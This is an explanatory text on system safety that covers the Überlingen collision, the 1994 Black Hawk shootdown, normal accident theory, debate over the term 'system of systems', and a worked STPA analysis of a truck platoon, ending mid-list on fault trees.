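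The remaining controller worked at two screens with different scales and on two radio frequencies. For most of the last five minutes he concentrated on a delayed Airbus bound for Friedrichshafen, whose tower he could not reach by telephone. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe got an automatic warning about the two aircraft and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

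| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts to instruct the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
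| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when they received the command to climb. The copilot, who had no official duty on that flight, pointed out that the instructions conflicted, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction seemed to settle which one to follow. He also told them that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left.

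TCAS sent nothing to the ground, so the controller could not know what it had commanded. He saw the Tupolev start down, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. He then missed the Boeing crew's report because it coincided with a call from the Airbus.

Either the controller or TCAS alone could have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have worked if TCAS had not reacted. Leveson notes that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The rules were unclear about which had priority. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but its rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command. The BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

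Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 it also asked for equipment that would send TCAS commands to controllers automatically. The rule would settle who has authority where TCAS and the controller overlap, and the equipment would help the controller keep an accurate process model.

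Both faulty parts and the interaction between them contributed to the Überlingen collision. The controller needed to act at least a minute earlier to keep the required separation, and he was working with too few staff and a faulty telephone. A backup can normally take over when the first safeguard fails, but here the controller's late instruction stopped the backup, the onboard collision-avoidance system, from preventing the collision.

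### The Black Hawk shootdown

The shootdown of two US Army helicopters over Iraq on 14 April 1994 involved many more controllers, whose models had been diverging for years. The incomplete radio list described in the previous section was only one of the differences between those models.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. The US Air Force controlled the fighters and the Army controlled the helicopters, from different bases in Turkey. Their chains of command met only at the head of the joint task force. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for tracking all the aircraft.

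The helicopters usually flew only to Zakhu, just inside the no-fly zone. The AWACS controller for aircraft on their way to the zone was supposed to hand each one over to a colleague when it reached the border. Handing over helicopters seemed wasteful for such short visits, so the crews had stopped doing it. That morning, however, the Black Hawks went on from Zakhu toward Irbil, deep inside the zone. Their pilots gave the route in code names for the towns, "Whiskey" to "Lima". The controller did not know where Lima was and did not look it up.

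The helicopters then entered the mountains and faded from the radar. A surveillance officer on the AWACS marked their last position on a senior colleague's screen, but the colleague did not respond, and the mark disappeared after a minute. The surveillance officer believed she was responsible only for aircraft south of the zone, while the controller for the zone believed she was also tracking aircraft inside it.

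Two F-15 fighters then arrived to search the zone for Iraqi aircraft. Under their orders, no allied aircraft could enter before this search. Commanders had made an exception for the Army's helicopters but had not told the fighter pilots. When the lead pilot reported a slow aircraft on his radar, an AWACS controller replied that he saw nothing there. After a second report, the AWACS crew confirmed a radar contact but did not identify it as friendly.

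The fighters also sent electronic queries that friendly aircraft should have answered with a code. The Air Force had introduced a separate code for the zone about two years earlier, but the Army's version of the daily orders left it out. The omission may not have mattered, because government investigators concluded that the fighters should have received a reply even with the wrong code. Nobody has fully explained why they didn't.

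The lead pilot flew past one helicopter at more than 500 miles per hour and, by his own account, got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each. He decided that the helicopters were Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds, and his training pictures had not shown these tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two" and later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Both pilots fired. Test pilots who repeated the manoeuvre for investigators could not identify the Black Hawks or see the American flags painted on them.

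Commanders above the pilots had wrong models too. The head of the task force often flew in the helicopters and heard their pilots report positions to the AWACS, so he believed its crew was tracking them. The briefings he attended for F-16 pilots included the helicopters' flight times, and he assumed every squadron received them. The F-16 staff collected these times themselves, but the F-15 squadron across the street did not. The task force's mission had changed in 1991, but nobody had updated its operations plan, and a post that linked the Army and the Air Force had disappeared.

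Leveson drew on the official investigations and two books, one of them by Joan Piper, the mother of a victim. The Black Hawk pilots seemed at fault for staying on the radio frequency used outside the zone, but Piper learned at public hearings that they had been told to do so as a safety measure. Her book is Leveson's only source for this. An investigation that stopped at the pilots would have recorded their compliance with the instruction as an error.

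The fighter pilots are harder to excuse because, according to Leveson, the rules required them to report to a senior officer on the AWACS before firing, and they did not. The helicopters were no threat to them and could not have escaped, so the pilots had no need to hurry. The exact violations are hard to prove because the rules are secret and the pilots' testimony changed, but the accident probably would not have happened without both their haste and the poor coordination. Afterwards, AWACS crews had to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters, and helicopter pilots had to listen to the same frequency as everyone else in the zone.

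### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems will always have accidents like these. He developed this view, known as normal accident theory, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Dulac and colleagues, who disagree with his conclusion, present his argument roughly as follows:

1. Some systems are interactively complex: their parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand.
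2. Some systems are tightly coupled: a change in one part rapidly affects many others, leaving little time or slack for recovery.
3. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unpredictably and spread before anyone understands them. People can neither foresee nor prevent all such accidents.
4. Attempts to make the system safer add complexity and so make these accidents more likely.
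5. Accidents are therefore inevitable in such systems, and nobody should build one whose accidents would be catastrophic.

Perrow supported the fourth step with cases in which safety devices caused harm. For example, engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick answered that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They called these high reliability organisations and studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They credited the good records to four habits. Everyone agrees that safety and performance come first. Staff train to act on their own in a crisis within a clear chain of command, so that even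 the most junior sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. The organisation learns from near misses and imagined accidents as well as real ones. It has backups for equipment and people, with at least three people controlling the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

Dulac and colleagues reject both positions, and they dispute the fourth step of Perrow's argument. They agree that redundancy adds complexity and often fails. For example, one airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. But they argue that Perrow treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary functions, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Some of these measures make a system simpler. Designers can also reduce the harm from accidents they didn't foresee. Lifeboats,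 for example, help whatever causes a ship to sink.

Dulac and colleagues reply to the high reliability researchers that the organisations they studied did not run tightly coupled systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors, limited and controlled the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. On this view, the good safety records support Perrow's claim that coupling matters. Dulac and colleagues also warn that local initiative can be dangerous where decisions interact, as they did before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized. The junior sailor's authority on a carrier is safe partly because he can stop a landing but can't order one.

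This reply could make Perrow's theory impossible to test if every system with a good record is found on inspection to be loosely coupled. Researchers would need to measure coupling before they look at the accident record. In air traffic control, one such measure is the time left to correct a mistake. At Überlingen the minimum separation that night was seven nautical miles, and the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second, so they had about 36 seconds left when they breached that minimum. Air traffic control is loosely coupled only while controllers keep aircraft apart, and it can become tightly coupled within minutes.

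The shootdown over Iraq shows that the case for decoupling controllers depends on also separating what they control. The Army and the Air Force had separate bases, orders and radio frequencies, but their aircraft flew in the same airspace. Separating only the controllers takes away the information they need to avoid each other.

Perrow's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because an inevitable accident can be rare. One that happens on average once in 10,000 years is inevitable if the system runs for long enough. Dulac and colleagues are right that designers can change the rate, but decoupling has drawbacks. In the invented line of vehicles, a longer gap would give each one more time to respond, but fewer could pass each hour. With vehicles five metres long travelling at 25 m/s, a one-second gap lets about 3,000 pass each hour, and a two-second gap about 1,640. Engineers can calculate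 the lost capacity, but they can't decide for everyone else whether the extra safety is worth it. If each vehicle has a different owner, it may not be clear who can make that decision.

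## What a system of systems is, and why Leveson rejects the term

Engineers would call a line of vehicles with different owners a system of systems, meaning a set of systems that work together but have separate owners and operators. Leveson thinks that the term does harm and that engineers should analyse such a set as they would any other system. Her critics answer that separate ownership changes what engineers can do about a hazard once they have found it.

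### Maier's definition

The usual definition comes from *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998), by Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation. It requires the parts, which engineers now call constituent systems, to be independent in two ways. Operational independence means that each part could still do something useful if separated from the whole. Managerial independence means that the parts' owners actually run them, at least partly, for their own purposes while they belong to the whole. An air defence network can qualify, because its radars and missile batteries may belong to different military services and can keep working alone. A single missile does not qualify, because its motor is useless without the rest of it.

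SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in an online handbook of systems engineering, lists three more characteristics that Maier identified. Evolutionary development means the system is never finished, because members and functions are added and removed over time. Emergent behaviour means the system as a whole does things no member does alone. Geographical distribution means the members are far apart, so they mostly exchange information rather than power or materials. Maier does not treat distance as part of the definition. He argues that if one authority buys and commands an entire air defence network, whether it fits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles does not affect whether it is a system of systems.

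Maier also divided systems of systems into three types by the strength of their central authority. Later writers added a fourth, called "acknowledged".

| Type | Central authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | An owner runs the whole for set purposes, and the parts normally obey | Most air defence networks |
| Acknowledged | A manager pursues an agreed purpose, but each part keeps its own owner and budget | A military programme linking several services' equipment |
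| Collaborative | A central body can propose standards but cannot enforce them | The Internet |
| Virtual | There is no central authority and no agreed purpose | A national economy |

The type determines who can change the parts. According to SEBoK's *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to require changes, while in the acknowledged and collaborative types the owners of the constituent systems decide for themselves. A network can also change type. The Internet began as a directed system under a US defence research agency. By the time Maier wrote, a volunteer body was setting its technical standards, and the only real penalty for ignoring them was that the large service providers might refuse to carry the offender's traffic.

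### Leveson's objection

Leveson criticised the term in a 2013 journal article, *The Drawbacks in Using the Term "System of Systems"*, and again in a 2019 white paper, *How to Perform Hazard Analysis on a "System-of-Systems"*. According to MIT PSAS, her research group's website, the white paper describes the term as misleading and an obstacle to progress, then applies STPA to an extremely complex defence system that she believes people had wrongly labelled a system of systems. Jakob Axelsson, a Swedish researcher, cites the 2013 article for the claim that safety is an emergent property, which engineers must address at the level of the whole system.

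The reasoning for this conclusion comes from Leveson's wider work. The parts of a system are usually systems too. For example, a railway contains trains, and a train contains a door system. Almost every system is therefore a system of systems, so the term doesn't distinguish one kind of system from another.

Maier concedes this point. He writes that a personal computer is a system of systems by the ordinary definition, because its disk drive and monitor are systems. He calls the term "infelicitous" and suggests "collaborative systems" as a better name. Another critic, Hitchins, used the phrase "The Ultimate Tautology" in the title of a 2009 paper on the subject, which is cited in O'Reilly's *Software Engineering, 10th Edition*.

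The term "system of systems" is redundant, but the more serious objection is that it can mislead engineers about safety. Safety is emergent, so evidence that two systems are each safe alone does not show that they are safe together. The term suggests finished products whose safety somebody has already established. Engineers who think this way will probably analyse each product separately, combine the results and check the connections, whereas Leveson would have them begin with the hazards of the whole system.

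The term may also persuade engineers that they need a new theory of safety before they can start. Leveson writes in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA can already handle very complex systems and accidents in which the parts interact badly without any failing. *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2024) does call for a radical change in safety engineering, but for all complex systems, whoever owns them.

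Leveson makes a good argument about how to look for hazards, but it does not show that ownership is unimportant. Although a system of systems is still a system, anyone who wants to change how its parts operate needs to know whether those parts have one owner or several.

### What separate ownership changes

Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, describe safety analysis as a matter of pragmatism rather than formal abstractions. By that standard, the logical redundancy of "system of systems" matters little if the term helps engineers avoid mistakes.

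Maier thinks it does. His main example is the International Space Station, which several national agencies were building when he wrote. The station needed one Russian component to stay in orbit, but NASA had little power to make the Russian agency deliver it on time, or at all. The design suited a project with one owner. If nobody had that much control, Maier argued, the designers should have duplicated major functions such as propulsion and life support, so that the station could work without any one partner's contribution. That would have cost more, and he accepts that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose.

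He also warns that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will expect cooperation they don't get. The designer of a directed system can, to some extent, require a part to behave in a way that is bad for that part. In a collaborative system, the part's owner will probably refuse. Safety constraints often require parts to behave this way for the good of the others. In the line of vehicles, a car that exaggerates every dip in speed mainly endangers the cars behind it, so its owner has little reason to pay for the repair.

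Axelsson and Kobetski, in *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, draw a separate need for risk analysis from each of Maier's five characteristics:

- Operational independence limits which remedies are feasible, though it may also provide systems that can stand in for one another.
- Managerial independence means that the organisations have to manage risk together, so the analysis must include them as well as their machines.
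- Evolutionary development means that analysts have to keep working after the network is in use.
- Emergent behaviour calls for a model with several levels.
- Geographical distribution calls for a method that copes well with software, because the members interact mainly by exchanging information.

Much of this list supports Leveson's position. STAMP already covers organisations, software and levels of control, and she tells engineers to reopen an analysis when its assumptions stop being true. Axelsson and Kobetski build their method on STAMP, add a layer for coordinating the constituent systems, and try the method on a platoon of trucks.

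Managerial independence is harder for STAMP to handle. Kobetski and Axelsson (2017), in *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, point out that the owners must agree on every safety requirement for the whole and weigh it against what they want from their own systems. It is often unclear who should check that they have complied. Because a system of systems keeps evolving, analysts may also have to work from a partial design. Independent development also makes it harder to turn engineers' informal knowledge of each system into safety requirements for the whole. Kobetski and Axelsson consider STAMP promising, but say it still needs a structured way to trade one owner's requirements against another's.

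Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, go further and call STPA "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems". They object that analysts using STPA examine one control action at a time, and so can miss dangerous combinations of actions, cascading failures, and machines that hold conflicting information about the state of the whole system. This is a reasonable worry about STPA, but it has little to do with ownership, since a dangerous combination can also occur inside one aircraft. It is also partly unfair to STAMP, because Leveson compared the process models of the two pilots at Bangalore and found that they disagreed about the state of their aircraft.

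Both sides agree that somebody has to examine the whole. They do not settle whether anyone can then impose a safety constraint on all the parts, and the answer varies a great deal from one network to another.

### The missile defence assessment

The US Ballistic Missile Defense System connects sensors on ships, early warning radars, command centres and ground-based interceptors to shoot down a missile at any stage of its flight. Different programmes had developed these parts independently, and some of the radars were upgrades of ones already in service. The Missile Defense Agency alone was responsible for joining them into a single system. That makes it a directed system of systems, and the agency could impose constraints on the whole system.

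*A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the agency used STPA to assess the remaining risk. Pereira was the system's safety officer, and Lee and Howard worked for a safety engineering company. The parts had their own safety programmes, but connecting them introduced new risks. The assessment came late because many of the parts were already mature when the agency combined them. Mature designs are harder to change, and analysts have to learn the system from existing documents, which may be wrong or out of date.

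The analysts first checked that each hazard already on record had a matching safety constraint. They then drew the safety control structure and used worksheets to assess whether each control action on it could become an unsafe control action. If so, they searched the requirements, designs and test records for evidence that the designers had dealt with the problem. If they found a gap, they recommended a change to the equipment, the maintenance and test procedures or the way operators worked.

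Pereira and colleagues report that the assessment covered the risks of connecting the parts, gave managers a sound basis for deciding which risks to accept, and helped them plan repairs. But they list no flaws in the real system, so outsiders cannot judge how much the analysts found.

They illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor system. Its fire control computer sends a "fire enable" command, which lets a launch station accept launch instructions. The computer is supposed to send this command only when an operator has given permission to fire and it has at least one active track, meaning a target it is following. Operators choose the conditions under which the computer drops an old track. If they switch off all these conditions, every track stays active, and an accidental permission to fire will enable the launch station even when there is no threat.

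Testing creates another hazard in the fictional system. Staff sometimes connect the launch station to a simulator instead of live interceptors. When they switch the connection, the fire control computer takes a moment to detect the change, and in that time it could send a command meant for the simulator to a station with live missiles. In both examples all the components work as intended, although an actual launch would require further mistakes.

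The stories fit Leveson's argument, because engineers who tested the computer and the launch station separately could easily miss both problems. They also show how much the analysts depended on access to the developers. In the example, the specification did not make clear what counted as an active track, so the analysts had to ask. Pereira and colleagues see an advantage in the method because the work is complete once the analysts have examined every control action, but somebody must first be able to list them all. An agency in charge of the whole system can get that list. Leveson's 2019 example was also a defence system, and armed forces usually have someone with the authority to order a change.

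### Fleets, streets and grids

A company that runs its own fleet of robots has even more control. Baumgart and Punnekkat tried STPA on driverless haulers that carry stone around a quarry. They call the fleet a system of systems, but the haulers depend on one fleet control system for their missions and barely pass Maier's tests. The company running such a site can constrain every hauler through its software and instruct the people driving the loader and excavator. Divided ownership therefore does not explain whatever STPA missed at the quarry.

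Suppose several competing robotaxi firms operate on one street. Axelsson's definition would leave them out, because it requires the members to collaborate toward a common goal. Maier would probably call them a virtual system. Leveson's broader idea of a system is more useful here, because it lets an analyst treat the whole street as one system. The cars can block or hit each other whether or not their owners have agreed to collaborate. No firm can impose a constraint on its rivals, but a public authority could if the law gave it the power.

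Without such an authority, the firms would need a reason to agree. Maier's example of a successful agreement is the MPEG video standard, which fixed how a device decodes a video and left companies free to encode it however they liked. The companies gained a larger shared market and could still compete. Robotaxi firms might similarly agree on the signal a car sends when it brakes hard, while keeping their driving software secret. They are less likely to accept a rule that slows one firm's cars to benefit another firm's passengers.

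STPA can still be useful when nobody is in charge. In 2023 Leveson's group applied it to the exchange of diagnostic laboratory data in the United States, which involves many government agencies, laboratories, healthcare organisations and companies. According to MIT PSAS, the researchers interviewed 50 stakeholders and identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios. They found that oversight was split between agencies, leaving gaps where no agency acted as controller. They recommended making someone responsible for those gaps, though others would have to make the appointment.

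The National Infrastructure Commission's *Emergent failure in infrastructure systems*, a British report, treats infrastructure as a system of systems and argues that this is different from a system that has got bigger. A national electricity grid is one example, and it does not fit any single type in the table. In many countries separate companies own the power stations and the lines, while a system operator balances supply and demand and can instruct large power stations to change their output. Connection rules can also constrain new equipment. The operator usually has much less control over solar panels and car chargers in people's homes, and it cannot give orders to a power station in a neighbouring country, even if the two grids are connected.

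A STAMP analyst can describe a system of systems by drawing its safety control structure, which shows who has authority over each part and where that authority stops. This is more informative for hazard analysis than classifying the grid as "acknowledged" or "collaborative", so Leveson is right that analysts can do without the term "system of systems". The term is still useful for warning designers that the controller at the top may be weak or missing.

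## STPA step by step, worked on a platoon of trucks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. The analyst chooses the losses to prevent, draws the safety control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and works out how each one could happen. The analyst also labels every result and links it to the results it came from, so anyone can trace a design requirement back to the injury or other loss it should prevent.

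Axelsson and Kobetski tried their version of the method on a truck platoon. A person drives the lead truck, and the other trucks follow closely under automated control. Engineers first wanted platoons in order to fit more vehicles on a road, but the main aim is now to save fuel, because a truck close behind another meets less air resistance. Each truck can still leave and drive alone, which makes the platoon a system of systems. The motor industry's safety standard covers only one vehicle at a time and only harm to people, so Axelsson and Kobetski needed a broader method.

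Their paper gives two short examples, one about injury and one about wasted fuel. Each follows a single path from a loss to a requirement. In the tables below, entries marked "paper" come from those examples, in simpler words, and entries marked "added" fill in more of the analysis. The labels are also added.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

Axelsson and Kobetski count only losses that result from being in the platoon. A fault that would endanger a truck driving alone belongs in that truck's own analysis.

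| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1: Someone in the platoon is injured | H-1: The gap between two trucks is too short (L-1) | SC-1: Trucks must stay far enough apart to avoid a collision (H-1) | Paper |
| L-2: The platoon does not save fuel | H-2: The gap between two trucks is too long (L-2) | SC-2: The gap between trucks must not be excessive (H-2) | Paper |
| L-3: Someone outside the platoon is injured | H-3: A truck is too close to a vehicle outside the platoon (L-1, L-3) | SC-3: Trucks must stay far enough from other vehicles to avoid a collision (H-3) | Added |

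The added row covers a motorcyclist cutting in between two trucks. *Hazard Analysis of Concept Heavy-Truck Platooning Systems* (Polinori, Rice and Monfalcone, 2021), a study for the US road safety regulator, lists this danger.

A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard (a short gap between trucks) rather than a hazard itself. Analysts who start from brake failure could overlook the ways a gap can shrink while the brakes work. "Trucks on a motorway" is not a hazard either, because a platoon has to be on a motorway to be useful. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this level and advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, since the list is meant to define what unsafe means.

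A constraint usually requires the opposite of the hazard. It can also state what must happen once the hazard has occurred, for example that the trucks must detect a short gap and widen it before they touch. At this stage the analyst does not specify a solution, such as a second radar, because that could rule out a better one.

### Step 2: the control structure

Axelsson and Kobetski divide a system of systems into three levels. Higher levels generally cover a wider area and make decisions that last longer. The table takes the members and most of what they control from their paper, and adds the feedback.

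| Level | Members | What they control | Feedback they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Truck owners and manufacturers, the body that sets common standards, the coordinator's operator | Whether different makes of truck can form a platoon | Reports of collisions, near misses and fuel use |
| Coordination | The platoon coordinator | Which trucks find each other, and when road conditions allow a platoon | Weather, road conditions, each truck's position and braking ability |
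| Vehicles | Trucks, their drivers and the platooning functions added to each truck | Speed and gap | Distance to the truck ahead, its speed and its radio messages |

The platoon consists of existing trucks designed to drive alone. To join it, each truck needs extra functions, which the paper calls "CS Δ", for the change to a constituent system. These functions may be software or hardware connected to the truck. They measure the distance to the truck ahead, exchange messages with other trucks over a short-range radio link, and control the truck's speed. The driver supervises both the truck and the added functions.

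A follower's platooning function resembles adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen distance from the one in front. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) shows a control structure for adaptive cruise control with the driver at the top, who switches the system on and off and sets the speed and distance. The system sends "accelerate" and "brake" commands to the car, and receives the speed, the distance and a signal if the driver overrides it. A platoon adds the radio link and the coordinator to this structure.

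In the diagram, commands go down, feedback goes up, and messages between equals go sideways. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command, and the later steps examine what happens if the command is not followed. The lead truck's radio report that it is braking could be drawn as a command to the followers or as information for them. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices usually make little difference. If the message is missing, the problem appears in step 3 as an action not given if the analyst drew it as a command, or in step 4 as missing feedback if the analyst drew it as information.

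The analyst can find gaps in the structure by asking what each controller is responsible for, what information it needs, and where that information comes from. A follower's platooning function must keep the truck at a distance from the one ahead, so it needs information about how hard its own truck can brake. That depends on the load and the condition of the tyres. A distance sensor and a radio link to the truck ahead don't provide either of these, so the designers need another source.

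The owners have to help with this step because some information about each truck is proprietary. The analysis can continue before the structure is complete, since one controller, one control action and one controlled process are enough to begin.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

In Leveson and Thomas's method, the analyst checks each control action against the four ways control can go wrong, one per row in the table below. One of these, wrong duration, applies only to actions that last for some time, such as braking.

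The analyst must state the context, because few commands are dangerous in every situation. Thomas gives the example of a computer shifting a car into "park", which is harmless at the kerb but dangerous at speed. The table covers two commands from a follower's platooning function.

| How the action is unsafe | Accelerate | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A-1: when the gap is at its upper limit (H-2). Paper | B-1: when the truck ahead is slowing and the gap is at its lower limit (H-1). Added |
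| Given | A-2: when the gap is at its lower limit (H-1). Paper | B-2: harder than the truck behind can match, when that truck is at its own lower limit (H-1). Added |
| Wrong time or order | A-3: before the truck ahead moves off, when the platoon restarts after a queue (H-1). Added | B-3: too late to avoid contact, when the truck ahead makes an emergency stop (H-1). Added |
| Wrong duration | A-4: continued too long, when a car has moved into the gap (H-3). Added | B-4: stopped too soon, when the truck ahead is still slowing and the gap is at its lower limit (H-1). Added |

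The full statement of A-2 has five parts: the follower's platooning function (the source) gives (the type) the accelerate command (the action) when the gap is at its lower limit (the context), which leads to H-1 (the link). The context has to describe the true state of the road. "When the function wrongly registers a long gap" would be a cause of A-2, and causes belong in step 4.

A control action can be unsafe even if it does not always lead to a hazard. A-2 may do no harm if the truck ahead is pulling away, but it stays in the table because STPA assumes the worst case. For the same reason, the analyst cannot remove B-3 on the grounds that the driver might brake instead.

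B-2 shows why it helps to consider more than one pair of trucks. A truck in the middle of the platoon must brake hard enough to avoid the truck ahead and gently enough for the truck behind to avoid it. If no level of braking does both, the gaps were too short before braking began. This can happen even if the followers, unlike the vehicles in the earlier example, do not enlarge each dip in speed. The table still considers one controller at a time, so it may miss other combinations of this kind.

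Each entry converts directly into a constraint on the controller. A-2 becomes "the platooning function must not accelerate the truck when the gap is at its lower limit", and A-1 becomes "it must accelerate the truck when the gap is at its upper limit". *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024) leaves this conversion until after step 4, because doing it here takes extra effort and step 4 does not depend on it.

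### Step 4: loss scenarios

An analyst finds loss scenarios by tracing the control loop backward from an unsafe control action to the reasons a controller might take it, and forward from a safe one to the reasons it might have no effect.

#### Backward from an unsafe action

Axelsson and Kobetski trace A-2 to a distance sensor that gives a wrong measurement. Leveson and Thomas would then ask why the measurement was wrong. Snow might cover the sensor, or, on a bend, a sensor that works perfectly might measure the distance to a vehicle in the next lane. Designers could deal with snow by adding a heater or a cleaner, but the bend requires a better way of identifying the truck ahead, so they need a more specific cause than "sensor error".

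The handbook gives four general reasons for an unsafe control action. Applied to B-3, the late braking, they suggest these added scenarios:

- **The controller fails.** The computer that runs the platooning function loses power just as the truck ahead starts its emergency stop.
- **The control algorithm is inadequate.** The function receives a radio message about the stop, but its designers programmed it to brake only when the gap begins to shrink.
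- **Another controller gives an unsafe input.** The coordinator set the gap for a dry road and has not changed it since the rain began.
- **The process model is wrong.** The radio message arrives late, so the model still shows the truck ahead at a steady speed.

A process model can also be wrong even when the feedback is correct. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose automatic brake controller uses wheel speed to tell whether the aircraft has stopped. During a skid, the anti-skid system can briefly bring the measured wheel speed to zero. The controller may then register that the aircraft has stopped and leave the brakes off while it is still rolling down the runway. The same error could occur in a platoon if a truck measured its speed only from its wheels and sent that measurement to the trucks behind it.

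#### Forward from a safe action

Even if the platooning function commands the brakes in time, the truck may not slow quickly enough. The command may not reach the brakes, or a valve may respond slowly. The driver may be pressing the accelerator in a truck designed to give the driver priority. The brakes may also work properly, but on a wet road with worn tyres the truck may slow less than the one ahead. The analysts add all of these scenarios to the list.

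The paper's scenario for A-1 is harder to classify. A follower is heavier than the lead truck and cannot accelerate enough to keep up. Axelsson and Kobetski treat this as a reason why acceleration is not provided. But if the platooning function did send the command, the problem is on the forward path, because the truck could not carry it out. The distinction affects the repair, because a better algorithm in the follower would not make its engine stronger, and the other trucks would have to adjust.

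For security, the analyst also asks at each point in the loop how an attacker could cause the same thing. A false message that the lead truck is speeding up could produce A-2.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in step 4 is to list single factors, such as "loss of power", without describing the situation. The analysis then resembles FMEA and can miss combinations of factors. Many of the loss scenarios that Berger gives for a driverless work machine are single factors of this kind, such as an empty battery in an identification tag.

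### Requirements on the trucks and the coordinator

Axelsson and Kobetski say that each requirement must apply to a particular constituent system or to the coordinator, because nothing else in the platoon can implement it.

| Applies to | Requirement | Prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each truck | Check the main distance measurement against another source, and return to manual control if they differ | A-2 | Paper |
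| Each truck | Tell the lead truck when it cannot accelerate enough; the lead truck then accelerates less | A-1 | Paper |
| Each truck | Widen the gap before returning control to the driver | H-1 | Added |
| Each truck | Start braking when the radio message arrives, without waiting for the gap to shrink | B-3 | Added |
| Each truck | Report its load and braking ability before joining | B-1, B-2 | Added |
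| Coordinator | Put the trucks in order of increasing ability to accelerate, with the slowest in front | A-1 | Paper, which does not say who does this |
| Coordinator | Accept a truck only if some gap satisfies both SC-1 and SC-2 | H-1, H-2 | Added |
| Coordinator | Order longer gaps, or end the platoon, when the road becomes wet | B-3 | Added |

Some of these requirements create new problems. Returning to manual control may suddenly leave the driver of a follower to handle a very short gap. Polinori and colleagues warn that a driver may not have time to react if the lead truck brakes just as the automation hands over. A truck at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) covers 37.5 metres in a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Handing over control is itself a control action, so the analyst should take it back to step 3. An obvious entry there is "given when the gap is shorter than a driver can manage",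 which leads to the added requirement to widen the gap first. The truck would have to do this with two distance measurements that disagree, perhaps by using the shorter one.

The requirement that the lead truck accelerate less is also incomplete, because a person drives that truck. The designers must either let the platooning function limit the driver's accelerator or show the driver a message and rely on the driver to respond.

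### Too close or too far apart

A longer gap makes hazard H-1 less likely but H-2 more likely, and Axelsson and Kobetski call this trade-off one of the challenges of building a platoon that works in practice. The constraints can be met together only if the shortest gap that avoids a collision is smaller than the longest gap that still saves enough fuel.

In an example with invented figures, two trucks travel at 25 m/s and both can brake at 6 m/s². The follower starts braking 0.2 seconds after the truck ahead and travels 5 metres in that time, so the gap must be more than 5 metres. If the owners consider the fuel saving worthwhile up to 12 metres, any gap between 5 and 12 metres satisfies both the safety and fuel constraints.

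If the follower carries a heavy load and can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 62.5 metres to stop, compared with about 52.1 metres for the truck ahead. The delay adds another 5 metres, so the gap must be more than about 15.4 metres, and no gap satisfies both constraints.

Putting the heavier truck in front helps because the follower can then brake harder than the truck ahead, and the gap shrinks by only about 0.6 metres before it starts to grow. The paper's rule of putting the slowest accelerator in front would often produce the same order, because a heavy load tends to reduce both acceleration and braking. But a truck with a powerful engine and worn tyres should go at the back based on its acceleration and at the front based on its braking. Polinori and colleagues list a difference in tyre wear between the trucks among eight hazards whose risk they could not reduce to an acceptable level.

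Stakeholders can rank the losses, and most would put injury above fuel. If they do, the coordinator should reject the second pair of trucks unless they change places. The ranking does not determine how much extra distance to allow for a late message or a wet road, and every extra metre reduces the fuel saving.

### How a fault tree of a platoon differs

Polinori and colleagues drew fault trees for platoons of two and three trucks. One of the trees starts from a collision: traffic stops unexpectedly and the following truck hits the lead truck, because the platoon did not keep a safe distance. It then divides into four branches:

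1. The lead truck's communication system fails.
2. The collision mitigation system fails, for example in its radar, processor or software.
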